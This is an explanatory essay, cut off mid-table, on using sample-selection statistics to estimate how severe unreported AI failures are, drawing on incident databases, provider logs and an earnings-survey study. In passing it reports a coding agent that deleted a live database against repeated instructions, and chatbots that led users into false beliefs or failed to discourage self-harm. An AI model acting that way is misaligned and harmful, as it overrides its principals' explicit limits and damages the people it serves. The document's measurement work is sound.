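# Can Selection Tests Reveal Under-Reported Severe AI Failures?

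## Harm records, missing cases and the upper tail

Companies that run AI systems keep records of cases in which a system did harm, and so do outside groups that watch the industry. Company records come from user complaints, flagged conversations and staff reviews, while public records rely mostly on news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in an OECD monitor. A community of contributors submits reports to the database, and the OECD fills its monitor from a news feed with the help of language models. Estimates of how bad AI failures get usually start from records like these.

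Suppose an analyst has such a file, with a severity score for each case, and wants to know how bad the worst 1% of all failures are, including unreported ones. If severe failures are less likely than mild ones to reach the file, the worst 1% of the file will be milder than the worst 1% of all failures. Inspecting the file will not reveal this, because a file that is missing severe cases can look exactly like the complete file of a system that seldom fails badly.

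Economists faced the same problem with wages in the 1970s. They could see what people with jobs earned, but not what people without jobs would have earned, and the two groups may differ in ways that surveys don't measure. The methods they developed for this problem, called "sample selection", are the main tools an AI analyst can borrow. The best known is James Heckman's model for correcting averages.

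### What the analyst wants to estimate

*Severity*, written Y, is the size of the harm from one failure. It could be measured in dollars lost, but records of AI failures often use an ordered scale. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Such scales are coarse for the most severe failures, which are the ones in question here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, level 5 covers financial losses from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two failures can get the same score even if one causes 100 times the losses of the other.

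One failure can also have many severity scores. The file behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) has 30 severity columns for each of its 1,498 incidents, with separate direct, indirect and inferred ratings for every type of harm. The analyst must choose a single Y before applying any of the methods. One option is the highest rating in any category, and MIT's *incident timeline* offers a view of that kind. The scores can also be wrong. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the language models doing the scoring occasionally invent details and that their ratings can cluster. This measurement error would distort the upper tail even in a complete file.

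Suppose a chatbot provider handles a million conversations in a month, and 10,000 of them do some harm. On a five-level severity scale, 7,000 of these failures are at level 1, 2,000 at level 2, 800 at level 3, 150 at level 4 and 50 at level 5. This severity distribution of all failures, recorded or not, is called the *latent distribution*, and nobody at the provider has ever seen it.

The *quantile* at rank τ is the lowest severity level for which at least a share τ of failures are at or below that level. The 0.99 quantile marks where the worst 1% begins. Here it is level 4, since levels 1 to 3 cover 98% of failures and levels 1 to 4 cover 99.5%. The *upper tail* means the most severe failures, those above a high quantile. Because the scale has only five levels, the cutoff falls inside level 4, and the worst 1% (100 failures) consists of all 50 failures at level 5 and 50 of the 150 at level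 4.

The provider does have a record of 900 failures that users flagged and staff then scored. D equals 1 for a failure in the record and 0 for one outside it. Two easily confused probabilities describe how failures enter the record. The *recording function* r(y) is the probability that a failure of severity y enters it. The *propensity score* p(z) is the probability that a case with observed characteristics z enters it, such as the topic, language and length of the conversation.

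The analyst would most like to have r(y), because the recorded distribution is just the latent one multiplied by r(y) and rescaled:

f(y | D = 1) = r(y) · f(y) / Pr(D = 1)

If r(y) is known and never zero, dividing by it recovers the latent distribution f(y). But r(y) depends on the severities of cases that nobody scored. *3.8 Nonignorable missing data* gives a textbook example using blood pressure. Of the recorded readings, 1.5% equal 100, and 12.2% of all readings are missing. If 5.8% of the missing readings would have equalled 100, then only 65% of the readings at 100 were recorded. In a real data set, a researcher could get the 1.5% and the 12.2% by counting, but would have to assume the 5.8% because nobody has the missing readings.

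Occasionally another source supplies the missing data. Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues (2018), in *Trouble in the Tails?*, linked a large American household survey to tax records, so they could see the earnings of people who had refused to state them. After adjustment for other characteristics, about 7% of men withheld their earnings through most of the distribution, compared with 19% in the top 1%. These rates measure a recording function, which is how the chance of a case being recorded varies with its size. AI failures have no equivalent of tax records that would allow the same measurement.

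### Three ways for severities to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. In the simplest case, the data are *missing completely at random*, meaning that every failure has the same chance of entering the record, whatever its severity or topic. If that chance is 9%, about 18 of the provider's 900 recorded failures will be at level 4 or 5 ("severe", from here on). That is 2%, the same share as in the latent distribution. With only 18 severe cases, the analyst loses precision, but the record is not biased.

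*Missing at random* is a misleading name for a weaker condition, which allows recorded and unrecorded cases to differ as long as observed characteristics account for the whole difference. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate it with simulated blood pressure readings. In their simulation, 80% of readings are missing for young people without heart disease and 10% for elderly people with it. The recorded readings are therefore too high on average, but within each group of similar patients, the recorded and missing readings are alike.

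For the chatbot provider, let 8,000 of the failures come from coding help, 40 of them severe, and 2,000 from conversations about personal matters, 160 of them severe. A contrast of this sort is plausible. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found moderate or severe potential in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. (They rated potential, mostly, and not harm that had happened.)

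If users flag 10% of the coding failures and 5% of the personal ones, regardless of severity, the record holds 800 coding cases with 4 severe ones and 100 personal cases with 8. Severe cases make up 12 of 900, or 1.3%, which is too low. The analyst can correct this with the propensity score by counting each coding case ten times and each personal case twenty times. The severe cases then come to 40 + 160 = 200, the right number.

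In this example the recording function already falls with severity: 6% of severe failures enter the record against 9% of the others. But severity plays no part of its own, because topic explains all of it. The word *selection* is reserved here for what topic and the other observed characteristics leave over, that is, for dependence between a failure's severity and its chance of being in the record once those characteristics are taken into account. Bollinger and colleagues write the absence of selection as a statement of independence, which in the present notation is

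f(Y, D | Z) = f(Y | Z) · f(D | Z)

When this fails, the data are *missing not at random*. Suppose people whom the chatbot harmed badly in a personal conversation seldom flag it, perhaps because they are ashamed or do not realise what happened. The record still has 100 personal cases, but only 2 are severe. The propensity scores are still 10% and 5%, so the analyst applies the same weights as before and estimates 40 + 40 = 80 severe failures. The estimated 0.99 quantile drops from level 4 to level 3.

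| How severities go missing | Severe cases among 900 recorded | Share in the record | Share after weighting by topic | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 18 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| At random, given topic | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Not at random | 6 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The dependence can run in either direction. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body-mass index in doctors' records, where high values are recorded more often because a doctor who sees that a patient is overweight has a reason to weigh that patient. Among chatbot conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a file of thumbs-down conversations would under-represent them. The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations showing that a user had acted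 on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with regret. An analyst should therefore not assume that severe cases are under-reported.

The analyst cannot tell which of the three cases holds from the record and the observed characteristics alone. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call "missing at random" fundamentally untestable, since a test would need the missing values. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*: for any model in which the missing values affect which data are missing, there is another in which they do not and which fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing cases. Econometricians call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine the quantity sought. A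 test for selection therefore needs either an additional assumption or another source of data.

### Whether unrecorded cases leave a trace

How much an analyst can learn about missing cases depends on where the file came from. The chatbot provider has an *interaction log* of all its conversations, flagged or not. The log includes the topic, language and length of each unrecorded failure, and only the severity score is missing. Corradi and Gutknecht (2019), in *Testing for Quantile Sample Selection*, assume this kind of data, with outcomes for selected cases only and characteristics for all cases. The analyst can then estimate the propensity score by comparing the cases that entered the record with those that did not.

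Everyone in a wage survey could earn a wage, but most conversations in a log did no harm, and the log does not mark the failures. The analyst can give harmless conversations a severity of zero and study all conversations together. If 1% of conversations are failures, the worst 1% of failures are then the worst 0.01% of conversations, so the analyst has to study the 0.9999 quantile instead of the 0.99 quantile. Alternatively, the analyst can have a classifier pick out likely failures first. The screening step that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If the conversations it missed differ in severity from those it kept, the screen adds some selection of its own. Claude's ordinary conversation data also have a limited retention period, so the same team had to study trends over time in user-rated conversations.

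Public incident databases are missing more information than the provider's records. The AI Incident Database accepts publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A failure that nobody made public has no entry, so the database lacks even its topic, date and language. An analyst can count the recorded cases on each topic but not the total number of cases, so the propensity score cannot be estimated from the database. Econometricians call such a sample *truncated* and a sample like the provider's *censored*. MIT acknowledges on its timeline page that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, but that bias cannot be measured from a truncated sample alone.

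Outside figures help a little. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them, and found two for 2024. Using OpenAI's published rates and estimates of user numbers, they put the true number of such conversations at about 2.4 million. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of ten, hardly any of these conversations reach the database. But an analyst cannot learn from an overall rate how the chance of recording varies with a case's characteristics, let alone with its severity. Methods that need a propensity score therefore suit a provider with a log. An analyst with only a public database has to make assumptions about r(y) or settle for bounds.

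### The excluded variable and the copula

Besides the log, the analyst usually needs an *excluded variable*, also called an instrument, which changes the chance that a case is recorded but has no other link to severity. Suppose the provider shows a larger report button to a random half of its users. If the button doesn't affect the conversations themselves, failures are equally severe in both halves, but more of them are recorded in the half with the larger button. If recording is unrelated to severity, given topic and the other variables in the log, the recorded severities should have the same distribution in both halves. If severe cases instead make up a larger share of the record in the half with the larger button, severe cases were missing from the other half.

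Bollinger and colleagues used the survey's interview schedule as their excluded variable. Interviewers visit households in the first and fifth months and telephone in the others. People answer the earnings question more readily face to face, but the month of the interview should be unrelated to their true earnings. Corradi and Gutknecht's tests work even when the excluded variable takes only a few values. They also let the analyst choose which quantiles to examine, which is useful to someone who cares mainly about the top 1%.

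Correcting for selection, unlike detecting it, requires a description of how severity and recording are related. This is usually done with a *copula*, a function that describes how two variables depend on each other, apart from their separate distributions. *Sample Selection in Quantile Regression* (Arellano and Bonhomme, 2016) gives each case two ranks between 0 and 1. U is the case's rank in the latent distribution of severity among cases with similar characteristics. V is its resistance to being recorded, and the case enters the record when V is no greater than p(z). There is no selection if U and V are independent under the copula, but if high U tends to come with high V, severe failures are more likely to go unrecorded.

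In the provider's personal conversations, 92% of all 2,000 failures are below the severe levels, compared with 98% of the 100 recorded failures in the example with selection. At a propensity score of 0.05, then, the copula maps the latent rank 0.92 to the recorded rank 0.98. An analyst who knew the copula could invert this mapping at every rank and recover the latent quantiles from the recorded ones. In practice, the analyst chooses a family of copulas, often with a single parameter for the strength of dependence, and uses the excluded variable to estimate that parameter. The choice of family is a substantive assumption. Arellano and Bonhomme note that without such restrictions, the data generally only narrow the latent quantiles to a range, unless some group of cases is certain to enter the record.

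The analyst first traces how failures reach the record, then fits Heckman's model for the average and finds a credible excluded variable. Next, the analyst runs tests at high quantiles and tries to correct the severity distribution. Where the assumptions do not hold, the analyst uses bounds and random audits of the log.

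## How a severe AI failure reaches the record or is lost

A failure has to get past several people before it appears in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages. Someone must detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. For a public database, the recording function r(y) is therefore a product:

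r(y) = s₁(y) · s₂(y) · s₃(y) · s₄(y) · s₅(y) · s₆(y)

Here s₁(y) is the share of failures of severity y that pass the first stage, s₂(y) is the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. Small differences compound across stages. If severe failures were 10% less likely than mild ones to pass each stage, they would be 47% less likely to reach the database. Differences can also offset each other. A severe failure that is half as likely as a mild one to pass the first stage but four times as likely to pass the fourth is twice as likely to reach the database.

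Mengesha and colleagues sort types of incident by how likely they are to be included, but they don't estimate how severity changes that likelihood at any one stage. The evidence on severity comes mostly from other work, some of which suggests that severe incidents are more likely to be included and some that they are less likely.

### From the harm to a database entry

Sudden harms are more likely to be detected when they are severe. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A death or a car crash is at least as hard to miss.

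People harmed through their beliefs may never notice the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that about 1 in 2,100 Claude conversations showed signs that the chatbot had led the user to a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and damage to their health. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. A person who believes the chatbot more firmly can suffer worse harm and has less reason to complain. The researchers could detect such harm only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

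Harm can also build up slowly. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 public incidents involving children. In one, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI. They point out that a relationship like this can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. The death brought the case to public attention. If a similar relationship left a child badly depressed, the parents might notice the depression but never connect it with the chatbot. The case would then be lost at the second stage, attribution.

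The effect of severity on attribution depends on how the analyst defines Y. When a driverless car hits someone, nobody doubts that software played a part. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single claimant has the resources to pursue it, and no journalist reports it. Severity probably makes attribution more likely if Y is the harm to the worst-affected person, but if Y is the total harm across everyone affected, some of the most severe failures have very little chance of attribution.

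AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers and payment accounts, make attribution harder still. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need an agent's activity logs to work out what went wrong, and that public databases usually lack them because they are sensitive. Providers keep some data only for a limited period, so the logs may be gone by the time anyone asks for them. A death or a lawsuit gives people a reason to preserve evidence, so severity probably raises the chance that a record survives, but only if someone detects the harm early enough.

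At the disclosure stage, companies have little incentive to report their own failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator and found that the company itself had reported the incident in only 33 cases. All 1,901 incidents were already public from other sources, so the true self-reporting rate, including failures known only to the company, could be lower or higher.

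The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Under US law, companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to count as important at a company the size of Amazon or Apple, even if it injured a worker. Severe harm to a victim makes this kind of disclosure more likely only when it also becomes a cost to the company.

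Sometimes a developer volunteers the information. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. No outsider could have counted those conversations. The statement later became the basis for an entry in the AI Incident Database.

How a case becomes public also affects how severe the recorded cases are. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents and noted whether each had harmed anyone. Of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 involved real harm. The other 285 came from researchers who had reported a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The overall share, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many records came from each group. If security researchers published twice as many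 demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents had become no safer.

The last two stages, capture and scope, depend on the database. The AI Incident Database has received 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932. Most contributors told its staff that they submit articles they happen to come across. So the press has to cover a failure, and one of a fairly small group of readers has to see the article. The OECD's monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can appear as a new incident. Because journalists return to severe cases more often, the monitor may count some severe failures several times. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their self-harm search on it for 2025, they got 77 matches, which fell to three individual cases after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

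Both databases aim to list distinct events. A harm that spreads thinly over years has no date and often no identifiable victim, so it tends to fall outside their scope however large it is. Weighting cannot restore a kind of harm that has no chance of entering the record, because there are no recorded cases of it to weight.

### Four sources of severity data

News-based databases are one of four sources an analyst might use. The four sources differ most in who decides to record a case and in whether the analyst can see unrecorded cases.

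| Source | What it contains | Who decides to record a case | Can the analyst see unrecorded cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-based databases | Incidents that became public, mostly through the press | Journalists, then contributors and editors (AI Incident Database) or a language model (OECD) | No |
| User flags and ratings | Conversations that users chose to rate | The user | Yes, with access to the provider's log |
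| Provider classifiers and reviews | Conversations that a model or a member of staff assessed | The provider | Yes, for as long as the provider keeps the log |
| Legally required reports | Incidents above a threshold set by law | The company that has to report | No, and outsiders seldom see the reports either |

### What the press picks up

Mengesha and colleagues expect harm to have the highest chance of inclusion when it is acute, dramatic, new and plainly due to AI, with a vocal English-speaking victim, and the lowest when it is slow and subtle and affects people whom journalists seldom hear from. Driverless-car testing is one area where the press record can be compared with a better source. California requires every company that tests driverless cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues,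 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database.

Between January 2019 and February 2025, the state registered up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in any month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and it rose to no more than 0.20 when Abraham and colleagues allowed for late reporting. Multiplying the database's counts by a constant would therefore not recover the full record, because the busy and quiet months would still be wrong.

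These counts do not show how severity affected recording. Abraham and colleagues say that the database under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones, which would mean that r(y) rises with severity for driverless cars. An analyst could check this by matching each database entry to its collision report and comparing the severity of those collisions with that of the rest. The California reports are the closest AI equivalent of the tax records that showed who withheld their earnings, though they cover only one technology in one state.

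The figures on chatbots and self-harm also suggest that the press picks up the worst of the acute cases. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimate about 4 million harmful conversations of this kind, and they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database. Six of these entries concern individual suicides, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three are safety tests, and three are articles about a wider pattern. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably did less harm than the six individual cases. But nobody knows how many deaths went unreported, so r(y) could be higher for deaths than for milder harm and still be far below one.

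Allmendinger and colleagues merged the two databases with a third and counted 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016. Overlap between databases can help an analyst estimate how many incidents all of them missed, but the estimate relies on assumptions that press coverage makes less plausible.

### What users flag

A provider's file of complaints depends on two decisions by the user: whether to rate the conversation at all, and which rating to give. For a failure of severity y,

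Pr(thumbs-down | y) = Pr(rated | y) · Pr(thumbs-down | rated, y)

Sharma and colleagues found evidence on the second factor in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Users who had acted against their own values gave the low ratings already mentioned, but users who had come to hold a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Both groups were harmed, and the difference in their ratings seems to depend on whether they noticed.

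Where there was only potential for distortion, the above-average ratings appeared in every topic area, so weighting by topic would not remove the pattern. This is direct evidence of selection in the sense used here, at least for the second factor.

The first factor is less clear. Anthropic, which makes Claude, thinks people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad, so the rated sample probably contains too many of both. If so, users who notice the harm are more likely to rate a conversation when the failure is more severe. The published thumbs-up shares cannot show whether this is true, because they leave out everyone who gave no rating.

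A provider could measure the first factor with data it already has. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(rated | severe) / Pr(rated) = Pr(severe | rated) / Pr(severe)

The provider would run the same classifier on rated conversations and on a random sample from the same weeks. If 1 in 500 rated conversations were severe, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the random sample, users would be rating severe conversations twice as often as the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues applied one set of classifiers to both kinds of data, but their random sample covers a single week in December 2025, while their rated sample covers a year.

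Matching the time period matters because users' habits change. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common among rated conversations. One possible reason is that better models made fewer obvious mistakes for users to complain about, so other problems made up a larger share of the rated conversations. An analyst who saw only those conversations could mistake that shift for a rise in severity.

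Sometimes the person harmed is not a user. Jiao and colleagues describe students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo who used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so they had no conversation to flag. The students who made the images got the output they wanted, so they had little reason to flag it. User flags are therefore close to useless for detecting harms like this, however severe.

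### What providers find for themselves

Providers can find far more cases by assessing conversations that nobody flagged. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 of their 1.5 million conversations, or more than 1,100 conversations in one week of traffic. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for severe potential to distort value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for severe potential to distort actions. Mild potential of each kind appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.

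The user no longer decides what enters the record, but the provider's choices can also introduce selection. The screening step in this study removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so it would also have removed failures in which Claude helped someone hurt a third party. Anthropic says that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss behaviour that develops over many of them. Such safeguards would probably be less likely to catch the slow harms that Jiao and colleagues describe, some of which are very severe.

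The log also leaves out anything that happens after the conversation. Someone who loses their savings on a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so, in which case the classifier rates the advice with no record of the loss. This is why Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. Even a complete review of the log can misjudge Y for the worst cases, because their consequences often happen outside the conversation.

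### What the law requires

Legal duties to report could fill this gap, because lawmakers usually aim them at the most severe cases. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, apply to only a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, so it has produced no reports yet. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

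Under a legal reporting threshold, the recording function r(y) is zero by design for harms below the threshold. Above it, r(y) would equal one if companies detected and reported every case. But a company cannot report a harm that it never noticed or never connected with its system, so the first two stages still apply. Companies also have to judge whether a case meets the legal definition, and Mengesha and colleagues think the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

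Analysts outside government gain little from these laws at present. The EU's rules do not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the two state laws do not require public disclosure either. California's rule on driverless cars is much more useful. It applies to every collision, however minor, and companies must also report how many miles their cars drove. Analysts can use this data to calculate what share of collisions are severe and how often collisions happen per mile, neither of which is possible with records limited to catastrophes.

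### How cases get their severity scores

The six stages end when a failure enters the database, but D equals 1 only if the failure also has a severity score, and some entries never get one. In 112 of their 1,331 incidents, Jiao and colleagues could not say what kind of harm an individual child had suffered because the reports gave too little detail. When it was unclear whether harm had fully occurred, they noted whether a worst case was plausible. Analysis of the upper tail depends on this kind of judgment. Two coders who made it separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

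Entries also differ greatly in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of instances of harm behind the 12 self-harm entries for 2025, and got a total between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two entries, one of them the entry about OpenAI's statement. Those two entries make up the upper tail if Y is the total harm per entry, with the individual deaths below them, but the deaths rank above them if Y is the harm to one person.

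When a language model chooses the severity level, the analyst also needs to know how often it is wrong near the top of the scale. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations on a four-level scale: none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of the truth for every conversation except the severe ones, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model distinguishes moderate from severe.

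Rating errors matter more when severe cases are rare. Claude rated 76 conversations in 100,000 as severe for distortion of reality. If it wrongly gave that rating to 38 in 100,000, half of the severe ratings would be false alarms. The same error rate would hardly affect the count of mild cases, which is more than 20 times as large.

On a coarse scale, a more severe level can also be more common than the one below it. The researchers used the same four levels to rate how far users treated Claude as an authority over them. Severe cases, at about 1 in 3,900 conversations, were more than twice as common as moderate ones. An analyst who assumed that each level was rarer than the one below would have predicted far too few severe cases.

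In the MIT data behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 are rated 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how far apart the levels are, so their average has no clear meaning and analysts need methods designed for ordered levels. The ten incidents rated 5 make up two-thirds of the worst 1%, which is 15 incidents. If incidents occur independently, a count of 10 is compatible with an expected number from about 5 to 18. Even a complete database would therefore give the rate of level-5 failures only to within a factor of about two.

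## How the upper tail can be wrong while the mean is right

The recording function r(y) affects the mean and the upper tail through different formulas, so a record can have exactly the right mean severity while most of the severe failures are missing. An analyst who doubts a record might start by comparing its mean severity with an outside figure, such as an insurer's total payout divided by the number of claims, but a match would not show that the rest of the record is accurate.

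### Two identities

Severities with a high recording rate get extra weight in the recorded average:

E[Y | D = 1] = E[Y · r(Y)] / E[r(Y)]

The denominator is the overall recording rate, Pr(D = 1). Subtract the true mean E[Y] from both sides, put everything over that denominator, and the numerator becomes E[Y · r(Y)] − E[Y] · E[r(Y)]. That is the covariance of severity and the recording rate, so

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, r(Y)) / Pr(D = 1)

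Call this the *mean identity*. The *tail identity* follows from Bayes' rule. For any threshold t,

Pr(Y > t | D = 1) = Pr(Y > t) · Pr(D = 1 | Y > t) / Pr(D = 1)

The recorded share of failures above t is the true share, times the recording rate above t, divided by the overall recording rate. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a record that misses 99% of all failures still has the right share of severe ones if it misses 99% of those too. In the chatbot provider's record with selection, 6 of the 200 severe failures were recorded (3%), compared with 9% of all failures. The tail identity therefore gives a recorded share of 2% × 3% / 9% = 0.7%, as before.

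Both identities hold for any severity distribution with a finite mean. The covariance sums contributions from all severities, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the tail identity, contributions from the top severities do not cancel with those from the rest.

### A record with the right mean and the wrong tail

Suppose failures have a severity of 1, 10 or 100, and there are 100,000 of them.

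| Severity | All failures | Recording rate | Recorded failures | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 6% | 4,800 | 80% | 73.0% |
| 10 | 19,000 | 9.22% | 1,752 | 19% | 26.7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Total | 100,000 | 6.57% | 6,572 | 100% | 100% |

The true mean is 0.8 + 1.9 + 1 = 3.7, and the mean of the 6,572 recorded failures is also 3.7. The shortage of failures at severity 100 lowers the recorded mean by 0.70, the surplus at severity 10 raises it by 0.77, and the shortage at severity 1 lowers it by the remaining 0.07.

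An analyst who scaled this record up to 100,000 failures would get the total harm right but would expect 304 failures at the top level instead of 1,000. The analyst would also attribute 8% of the total harm to those failures instead of 27%, and might put most of the safety budget into the middle level. Checking a quantile would reveal the error only if the quantile were high enough. The true 0.99 quantile is 10, the same as in the record, but the true 0.995 quantile is 100, while the record gives 10.

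The example may look contrived, since the rate of 9.22% was chosen to make the errors cancel. But for a wide range of recording rates at the top level, some rate at the middle level does the same job:

| Recording rates at severity 1, 10 and 100 | Recorded mean | Recorded share at severity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 10.83%, 0% | 3.7 | 0% |
| 6%, 9.22%, 2% | 3.7 | 0.3% |
| 6%, 6%, 6% | 3.7 | 1% |
| 6%, 2.78%, 10% | 3.7 | 1.8% |

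So a record can have the correct mean and still contain no severe failures, or nearly twice the true share of them.

Exact cancellation requires a recording function that rises over some severities and falls over others. If r(y) only falls as severity increases, the covariance is negative and the recorded mean is too low. The error can still be too small to notice, especially on a short scale. On the provider's five-level scale, if no level-5 failures are recorded and all other failures have the same chance of being recorded, the average level drops only from 1.425 to 1.407, or about 1%, even though the most severe level is missing entirely. If the losses were in dollars and each level represented a loss 100 times that of the level below, the mean would fall drastically.

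### Earnings that people would not state

The survey study by Bollinger and colleagues, which supplied the recording function for men's earnings, is also the best real example of a correct mean with a wrong upper tail. It used the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, the source of official US figures on income and poverty. The sample was 508,288 workers aged 18 to 65 from the 2006 to 2011 surveys, about 23% of whom had not given their earnings. The researchers linked 86% of the sample to Social Security earnings records, so they could look up what most of the people who hadn't answered had earned.

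The link was incomplete, mainly for immigrants without US citizenship. The researchers gave extra weight to linked workers who resembled the unlinked ones. This assumes that linked and unlinked workers with the same characteristics earn similar amounts, the same missing-at-random assumption that the study rejects for survey answers. The researchers defend it by noting that only 0.5% of people had opted out of being linked and that most failures came from missing personal details. That seems reasonable, but the benchmark still rests partly on an untested assumption.

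The lowest and highest earners refused to report their earnings more often than those in between. Before any adjustment for other characteristics, 27% of men in the lowest tenth of earners refused, compared with 18% between the median and the 80th percentile and 32% in the top 1%. The figures for women were 21%, 18% and 24%. The response rate was 68% among the top 1% of men and about 80% overall, so the tail identity implies that top earners' share of the men who answered was about 15% lower than their share of all men.

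Observed characteristics explain little of this. When the researchers ranked workers by the earnings that their education, occupation and other characteristics would predict, the U-shape was much weaker. People refused because their earnings were unusually high or low, not because they belonged to groups that tend to refuse, so weighting by characteristics would not remove the selection.

The researchers first fitted a straight line relating refusal to the logarithm of earnings, which on its own would have missed the U-shaped pattern. For men, a 10% rise in earnings went with a refusal rate just over a tenth of a percentage point lower, because the two ends of the U almost cancelled out, as in the mean identity.

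Averages were nearly correct for the same reason. People who answered had average recorded earnings of $47,895, against $48,478 for all linked workers, so their average was 1.2% too low. On a logarithmic scale, and after adjustment for workers' characteristics, the average for men who answered was about 1% too high. The direction of the error depends on the scale because dollars give more weight to the missing high earners and logarithms give more weight to the missing low earners. Similarly, if an analyst of AI failures scores harm on a logarithmic scale, or on levels that each cover a tenfold range, a small error in the average score does not imply a small error in average harm.

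The researchers estimated the earnings gap between men and women who worked full time all year at several quantiles, once with everybody and once with only those who had answered. The average gap was nearly the same in both, but the estimates differed more in the upper tail. At the 0.99 quantile, leaving out the people who refused made the gap too small by 0.1 on the log scale, or nearly a quarter. The gaps between white and black men and between white and Hispanic men were off by about 20% at the highest quantiles. High-earning white men had been especially likely to refuse.

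Nonresponse also distorted measured changes in earnings. The survey visits many households in two successive years, and some people answered in only one. Earnings fell by about 2% on average among those who answered only in the first year, rose by more than 5% among those who answered only in the second, and rose by about 1% among those who answered both times. So whether people answered depended on how their earnings had just changed, and a record could misstate a trend even if its average in each year was nearly right.

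The answers people did give were also less extreme than the official records. Low earners tended to overstate their earnings and high earners to understate them. Missing cases and reporting errors therefore both narrowed the distribution. If the people or models that score AI failures avoid the highest level, the same two problems will combine, and correcting for selection will fix only the missing cases.

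### How close the correction came

Because the official records contained the missing earnings, Bollinger and colleagues could also test a correction for selection, which analysts can rarely do. They used the copula method of Arellano and Bonhomme, with the survey's interview schedule as the excluded variable. The method used earnings only from people who had answered. The benchmark combined those survey answers with official earnings for people who had not.

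They compared four measures of inequality, averaged over six years. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. The other three are ratios of quantiles. For example, 90/50 is the 0.90 quantile divided by the median.

| Method | Gini | 90/50 | 50/10 | 90/10 |
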